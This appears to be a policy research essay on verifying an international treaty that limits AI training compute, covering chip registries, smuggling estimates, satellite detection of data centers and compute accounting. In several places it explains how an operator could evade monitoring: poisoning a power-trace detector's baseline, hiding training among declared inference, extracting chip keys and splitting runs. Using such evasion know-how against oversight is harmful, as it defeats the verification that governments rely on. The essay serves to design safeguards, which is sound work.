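A chip registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their material, but it would track individually numbered chips instead of kilograms. The packaging plant would record each chip's type and serial number. Each later holder would report receiving the chip and passing it on, and the authorities would normally refuse any transfer to a buyer outside the monitored system. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers in a data center with those in the registry. A fab that could not be tracked would have to stop making AI chips.

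Such a comparison found a gap at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled to China, but allows that perhaps none of them were. The comparison could not show where the missing chips had gone. A register that recorded every transfer would at least identify their last declared holder.

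Chips could also help to confirm their own location. The manufacturer would give each chip a secret digital key, and a trusted server at a known address would send it a message that only the holder of the key could answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A server can limit where a chip could be by sending it a request and timing the answer. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers from the server. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's cryptographic key and uses it to answer from another machine. A chip with no network connection can't answer at all, so a long silence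 would have to prompt an inspection.

The Chip Security Act, which was moving through the US Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) from the British think tank Chatham House.

Koopmanschap and Barten think controlling new chips is technically feasible today. If tracking failed completely, governments could still halt production by closing only a handful of plants. A plant able to make frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build secretly. They expect secret plants to become realistic if a dangerous model ever needs only a few simple chips, although even then the plant would be easier to find than the small data center it supplied.

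New chips also soon account for most of the computing power ever sold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues and the past year's sales are counted as 1 unit, all sales so far total about 1.7 units, and next year's would add 2.5. A registry of new chips that opened today would then cover about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold after one year, and 84 percent after two.

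That calculation assumes the boom continues. Some treaty proposals would cap chip production, and under a cap the unregistered chips would remain a large part of the total until they wore out. The more a treaty slowed the industry, the more it would depend on finding the chips that companies had bought before it took effect.

### How much of the existing stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Their figures come from Epoch AI and almost certainly count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference between the units matters because inspectors have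 to count physical chips. One Google TPUv7 equals 2.3 H100s, while an Nvidia A100 from 2020 equals about a third of one.

Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million H100-equivalents without tracing the chips themselves. It started with the revenue of Nvidia and other chip companies, then divided the chips among the large buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending. For example, it attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft and calculates the number of chips from that. This is a sensible way to study an industry that publishes few figures, but a treaty would need delivery records, which the companies have and a government could demand.

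A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which would help inspectors considerably. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies already report to regulators and shareholders, and they could declare most of the world's AI chips.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to everyone else. Much of the 3.36 million probably belongs to ordinary businesses that Epoch AI has not listed individually. Dozens of smaller cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips, and governments from Canada to Singapore have backed national computing projects. The carmaker Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave on the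 order of a million unaccounted for.

Although a million H100-equivalents is a small part of 20 million, a single cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size projected for the largest runs of late 2026, in 29 days. The estimate is also only as reliable as the data behind it. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had overstated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, about as many as might be hidden, because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category.

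An inspector can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are or who uses them. American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Inspectors need other methods to find the data centers, such as satellite images and electricity records.

### What export controls show about smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first version of the rule relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with each other. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of these controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes this as a mistake. Manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later, and a company with weaker chips could compensate by using more of them. The United States tightened the rules a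 year later, which increased the incentive to smuggle chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted on the way to their buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell. Both approaches depend on guesses. Epoch AI considers it plausible that anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of diversion is discovered.

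Two earlier estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025 to get a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

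In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Some smaller operations were surprisingly open. One $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation in person. Even so, Epoch AI counts the chips as diverted.

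Huawei reportedly got around the controls at an earlier stage of the supply chain, by using front companies to order processors for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC. A registry that began at the packaging plant would have listed the wrong owner for those chips. American rules now presume that an advanced die from an unapproved designer is meant for a data center, and the manufacturer must show otherwise before treating the die as uncontrolled.

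Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past US export controls. The total, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the world's stock, and American companies hold many times more. The controls have kept most of the chips out of China, which is a reasonable success for an embargo meant to preserve a lead. A treaty would need to do better, because the smuggled chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days if they were all in one place, though dealers seem to have sold many of them a few hundred at a time.

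American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the government moved to case-by-case licensing of exports to China for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales increase China's supply of high-end chips and make enforcement harder. Even with good tracking, an exporting country can control where chips go only as long as it keeps its restrictions in place.

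### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese developers could get around the import restrictions by renting Nvidia's best processors in another country. The New York Times reported, for example, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia. A registry would show these chips where they were supposed to be, even though a Chinese company was using them.

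The US government tried to close this gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000, which puts the limit at around 750 H100s. That many would need four years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

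Several details of the rule resemble what a treaty would need. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule also applies to later owners who start serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

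The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which released the rule a few days before it took effect, presents it as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026). While extending controls on hardware, the rule also formally removes a January 2025 export control on model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

Early reports suggest that the new rule matters to Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best open-weight models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI might have to delay a model of about 3 trillion parameters until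 2027. Chips are only part of the reason. American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which other developers train on the answers of their models.

Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies no longer need the best chips. A developer known for getting a lot out of limited hardware still expects to take twice as long if it can't get more.

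### What China can make itself

China's domestic chip industry could eventually make all of these controls irrelevant. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, although American controls were supposed to hold Chinese manufacturing at around 14 nanometers. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older equipment to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

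China's output of AI chips is still small. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's newest processor is still slower than the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. High-bandwidth memory probably limits Chinese production more than processor dies do, but this limit may ease in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

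China will probably take longer to develop EUV machines than memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, ASML's monopoly should last a few more years, which is long enough to help start a treaty but not to sustain a permanent one.

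### Would a treaty do better than an embargo?

Chatham House argues that it is outdated to see chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Developers can also improve their models through better algorithms and design, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals despite having less hardware. Chatham House also argues that countries now compete over how widely they can use AI as well as over who has the best model, and that smaller models are often good enough for widespread use.

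The point about wider use matters greatly for economic competition but very little for a ban on frontier training, which could leave small, useful models alone. Better algorithms, which no registry can prevent, are a much more serious problem. Smuggling is a weaker argument against a treaty than against an embargo. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise online and talk to reporters. If China joined a ban, its police could arrest these dealers, and its customs officers would have a reason to compare records with Malaysia's.

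Chatham House's own recommendations support this reply. The institute wants governments to combine several controls, including compute thresholds, and warns that countries acting alone leave gaps between jurisdictions, where most evasion takes place. A treaty that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would cover ASML, TSMC and the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory. Including China as well would close the largest market for smuggled chips.

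A treaty would do less to stop a government that signed and then cheated. Such a government could let its fabs underreport their output or register chips to a front company, like the one Huawei reportedly used to buy from TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. At a minimum, SMIC, Huawei and CXMT would have to admit foreign inspectors to their plants, and American companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors.

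A coalition of chipmaking states without China could keep it far behind in total computing power and still fail to prevent it from training a frontier model. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only 1 or 2 percent of America's, but that is still between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, counting each B300 as about 2.5. If Huawei could make that many chips work together efficiently, one year's production could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in two and a half to six months.

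## Finding data centers by their size, heat and electricity use

A registry of new chips would miss chips that companies bought before it opened and chips that a country outside the treaty made for itself. Inspectors would have to find these chips where they run. The largest clusters are fairly easy to find because they are industrial plants with their own substations and cooling machinery, but small ones are very hard to find. The smallest facility that outside monitoring can reliably find, called the detection floor, therefore determines how strict a limit a treaty can enforce from a distance.

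### Why a large cluster is conspicuous

An H100 can draw 700 watts. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans. It rates each server at 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per H100. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, puts the power capacity of a typical new data center at about 20 megawatts (MW). That would run about 16,000 H100s or supply about 20,000 American homes.

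Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Operators keep their server rooms between about 18 and 27°C, because hot hardware wears out faster and can catch fire. Cooling takes roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's power. To remove the heat, large sites have rows of cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls. From above, air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. Cooling towers, which cool by evaporating water, have fewer, much larger fans.

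A big data center also needs a substation to bring power from the grid, and backup generators in case the grid fails. The generators usually burn diesel and stand in rows beside the main building. Epoch AI treats the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation as the mark of a modern AI data center. A warehouse can cover as much ground, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

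Large sites can also be found through permit records. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. It may also give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Many local governments put these documents online. Outside the United States, records vary widely, and some sites have no public records.

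Satellite images can show land being cleared for a data center, which gives outsiders some warning before it operates. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The warning is shorter if the owner starts with an existing building. At Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis, workers began clearing land next to such a building in February 2025, and the first large group of chips was running by October.

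### Measuring the largest sites

By late 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI estimated that its computing equipment alone could draw 1,246 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had a capacity of 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 had as much computing power as 1.475 million H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. Microsoft plans a larger site in Wisconsin that would reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

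Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a news report or a company announcement, then search for the site in satellite images. For example, they learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing that these were in Madison County, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

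Once they have located a site, they count its cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans. The power available for computing then follows:

computing power supply = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and electrical equipment, which the cooling system also has to remove. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

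Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values based on other evidence, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same values, so this was not an independent test. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated that a building used 1,500 MW, though it was far too small to use that much power.

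An estimate of a data center's power use is more convincing when several kinds of evidence support it. In June 2026, the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 suggested about 850 MW for computing and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) settled on 946 MW, based on the chips and power that the company had described in a stock market filing. The analysts knew what the filing said when they made their estimates, but an invented figure for a site like this would also have to fit the cooling equipment and the turbines.

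Images can also show whether a site is running. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia is a useful test because China publishes much less about its data centers than the United States does. The images showed cars parked outside individual buildings and colored smears, which spinning fans produce, and from these Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that the buildings had started operating. Water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that one building was still operating nine months later. Only two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI work.

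Identifying the hardware inside a data center is much harder. Horinger has an estimated 170 MW of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2, which has newer Nvidia chips, the figure is 0.84 kilowatts. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

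Even so, outside observation is a good way to check what an owner declares. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was at best nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the original Colossus site when the company had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. A treaty inspector would compare a government's declarations with satellite and aerial images in the same way.

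Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. The survey had covered only about 15 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. So a small research group with no power to demand documents has found perhaps half of that capacity. The rest is not necessarily hard to find, because the survey mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and American sites that will stay below about 100 MW.

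But most of the sites in the survey belong to companies that willingly announced them. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers that nobody has mentioned. Even very large ones may look too generic to pick out without a rough location, and automatic detection is still mostly an idea.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

The best public evidence on how small a detectable data center can be comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They use this result and their own study of cooling equipment to estimate that the smallest detectable data center has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW.

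Cooling equipment gives a physical reason for a lower limit of about this size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it produces enough heat to justify large cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have, is enough for 100 H100s.

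Still, 10 MW is a rough figure, because the sample included only four small sites. If the program could find half of all small data centers, it would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies, or anyone making more effort, might find smaller sites.

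The floor could also be higher. Some standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so for now some sites well above 10 MW lack the feature that analysts rely on most. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Deliberate concealment makes the floor even less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

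Another problem is the number of data centers that inspectors would have to rule out. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 MW. If sites down to 0.1 MW are included, their estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, only a small fraction of which held large AI clusters. These ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals, and the true numbers are probably higher, because public data is poor on Chinese sites and on data centers that companies build for their own use. If 100 teams of inspectors each visited one site a week, they could see 1,325 sites in about three months, but 30,000 would take nearly six years.

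A search would also turn up buildings that are not data centers. Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have 5,000 false alarms to check, almost four times Pilz and Heim's highest estimate of the number of large data centers worldwide. Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW is for finding real data centers and doesn't measure how often the program would raise false alarms.

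Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night. However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw high, steady loads. Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to tell apart from AI sites because they too are buildings full of processors. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the sites that could be mistaken for data centers also include cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of such sites in the United States alone.

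A thermal image can reveal that a building uses a lot of power, and so catch an owner who says it is empty, but here too somebody has to go inside to learn what the processors are. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mining company's large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image was detailed enough to show which cooling systems and substations were active, but not whether the processors were built for bitcoin mining or for AI.

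Combining methods helps because each can catch sites that the others miss. A site that looks like an ordinary factory may have an unusual electricity bill, and a site with a normal bill for its district may have too many chillers. However, only satellites work without the consent of the country being monitored. Aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of its utilities. A coalition would therefore have only satellites to monitor a country that had refused to join, which is where it would most need good tools.

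### From a training limit to megawatts

Treaties would limit training compute, which satellites cannot see, so it is necessary to convert one into the other. Rearranging the formula for breakout time gives the number of chips, and the power follows from that:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (useful speed of each chip × length of run)

power needed = chips needed × power per chip

Assume again that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 29,000 chips and 29 MW. The table gives the results for other sizes.

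| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Compared with a floor of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | 29 times as large |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | About three times as large |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Equal |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Less than a third |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | About 3 percent |

One kilowatt per chip is an approximation. The run of 10^26 FLOP would need 37 MW with the 1.3 kilowatts per chip implied by Nvidia's server rating, and 24 MW with the 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2. Both are comfortably above the floor. The run would need 61 MW with chips like those at Horinger. Export controls on the best chips therefore also help inspectors, because a country that has to use less efficient hardware needs a bigger and more visible site for the same run.

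The length of the run matters more. A site at the 10 MW floor could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about 1.3 × 10^26 in a full year. A patient violator could therefore pass a limit of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months without exceeding the floor. A limit of 10^27 leaves a much better margin, because the same site would need almost eight years to reach it, and its chips would be badly out of date by then.

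Better chips will gradually reduce these margins. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every 7, which implies that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every two years. The detection floor depends on heat and equipment, so it should stay at roughly the same number of megawatts while the number of H100-equivalents that fit under it rises. If the trend continues, a 10 MW site built with the best hardware of late 2028 could do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

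### High limits and low limits

The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the top of that range, outsiders could do much of the monitoring on their own. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP at one site would need 290 MW, more power than the biggest factory in most cities uses. Such a site takes a year or more to build, and fairly cheap satellite images can show its equipment. Even if the true detection threshold were five times higher than Koopmanschap and Barten think, the site would still be well above it.

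At the bottom of the range, outside observation is close to useless. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 290 H100s, which fit in 37 servers and use as much electricity as 300 American homes. No plausible improvement in satellite images would make such a site stand out among millions of ordinary buildings. Governments that want a limit this low, as Scher and colleagues do, need other ways to locate the chips.

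Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach the same view. They would mainly track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because chips are closer to what a treaty is meant to control. A developer might also split a training run between several sites, each too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers if they are worried about a well-funded government.

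Chip records and searches for buildings also make each other easier. Each hidden site that inspectors found would account for some of the missing chips, and the records would show how many were left to find. The million or so H100-equivalents that may stay unaccounted for would be enough for 100 sites just large enough to detect, or for more than 3,000 smaller sites that could each complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Satellites might find some of the larger sites but almost none of the smaller ones.

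Inspections can settle cases where images are inconclusive. For *nuclear safeguards*, the IAEA has its own team of satellite image analysts but also sends inspectors to sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. It adds that data center suppliers could help, because a large site needs many specialized components besides its chips, and records of those sales may reveal a building that no government has declared.

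A mediocre search method would be much more useful if a coalition also had the right to inspect suspect sites. If the coalition saw an unexplained 15 MW load in another country, it could send inspectors to compare the serial numbers on any AI chips there with the registry, rather than only argue about whether the site was a bitcoin mine. This would still depend on the host government letting inspectors in promptly. A refusal would be strong grounds for suspicion but would not reveal what was inside.

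## Checking what known chips are used for

Inspectors who have found AI chips and matched their serial numbers to a registry still don't know what the chips have been used for. To enforce a limit stated in FLOP, they have to account for the chips' working time, much as the IAEA accounts for the plutonium in a plant.

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator declares the work that the chips have done, inspectors check the declarations, and then they calculate whether the time left over was enough for a violation:

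unexplained compute = (number of chips × usable speed × time) − verified compute

A cluster of 20,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take four years, so if the limit were that high, inspectors could mostly leave the cluster alone. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 40 percent of the year's computation, which is hard to hide in the cluster's records. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 0.4 percent, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.6 percent of what the cluster did.

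### Declarations and inspectors

Cloud companies already keep much of the information a declaration would need. They record which chips each customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Billing records are in the first level. However, a company can falsify its records, and a government cheating on a treaty could order it to.

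The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore place American and Chinese inspectors in data centers. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit all its training code and data, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This fallback works today, because a power meter is enough to show that a data center is off, but the chips' lawful users would also lose access to them.

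Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors on site. Unlike a meat inspector, who can see the carcass, an inspector in a data center cannot see what the chips are being used for. The inspector can mainly stop the owner from adding chips, changing the wiring or tampering with the instruments.

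### Measuring power

Chips in a training run compute in step, pause to exchange results and start again, while chips that serve customers follow irregular demand. The two kinds of work therefore tend to differ in their patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using measurements of these patterns has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody had systematically tested the method against operators trying to disguise their work, so Ansari thinks it can be used only where the operator cooperates.

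Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a small test of whether the current GPUs draw can reveal undeclared training. A coil recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPUs were idle, training or running inference. Kimpson fitted a detector to only the idle and inference recordings, so that it would flag anything unlike them. He then disguised training in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

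These are very good results, but two problems would matter in a real data center. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 20,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate held, inspectors would receive over 2,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips, so inspectors could probably ignore most false alarms by responding only when many chips raise the alarm together. The second problem, which is harder to solve, is that inspectors must first make a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training as normal, and will then miss it without any sign of a fault.

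Detecting five disguises also does not show that a verifier could detect others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out, whatever the operator did. For Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case figure was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, so the record ruled out nothing. One schedule could hide at least 41 percent while keeping total energy use at the expected level. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and every other restriction was in place.

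For the 20,000 H100s, 5.9 percent of a year's work is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 15 runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. At a site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, it is about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Power measurements alone are therefore not enough to verify that the largest sites comply with even the highest proposed limit. They are more useful for checking that a declaration is roughly right, and Ansari rates them as deployable now only for such coarse detection.

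### Watching and limiting the network

Inspectors can learn more from the data that passes between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes network taps, devices that copy this traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with the work the operator declared. Taps could be added to existing clusters, but nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the copied traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

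A simpler approach is to make training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Chips that train a model together must exchange corrections to its weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of corrections at two bytes per weight is 810 gigabytes, which would take 1.8 hours to send over a link of one gigabit a second. In ordinary training, chips make this exchange every few seconds. A chatbot could still run over such a link, because it only has to send its user a page of text, which is a few kilobytes.

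Inspectors could check these limits by looking at cables and switches, without seeing any code. Ansari rates limits imposed by external equipment as near-term and limits built into the chips as speculative. The method works only while training needs a lot of communication between chips, and researchers are steadily reducing that need.

### Re-running samples of the work

The most direct way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the work. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data the model processed between them. It also gives the verifier a hash of each copy, a short string that would change if anyone later altered the copy. The verifier picks an interval at random, starts from the saved weights, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

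Random sampling works well against large violations and badly against small ones. If re-running a false entry always exposes it, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^samples

An operator who hid a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year's work on 20,000 H100s would have to falsify 40 percent of the log. Inspectors who checked six random samples from the log would have a 95 percent chance of catching this. Hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP would require falsifying only 0.4 percent of the log, and inspectors would need about 750 samples for the same chance of catching it.

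The assumption that re-running always works is optimistic. Ansari notes that current schemes of this type are not provably secure and rates them as requiring research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to pass the test among the unsolved problems. The verifier also has to repeat the work on a computer that both governments trust not to leak the developer's model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

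### Meters inside the chips

A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find software faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers them adequate for domestic rules that companies are willing to follow, but weak against an adversary.

Two sturdier designs exist on paper. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of the chip when an authorized allowance of computing runs out. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The other puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor all instructions and data passing in and out. This could link the counts from many chips to a single model, which is necessary because a training limit applies to the whole run and a counter on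 one chip measures only that chip's share.

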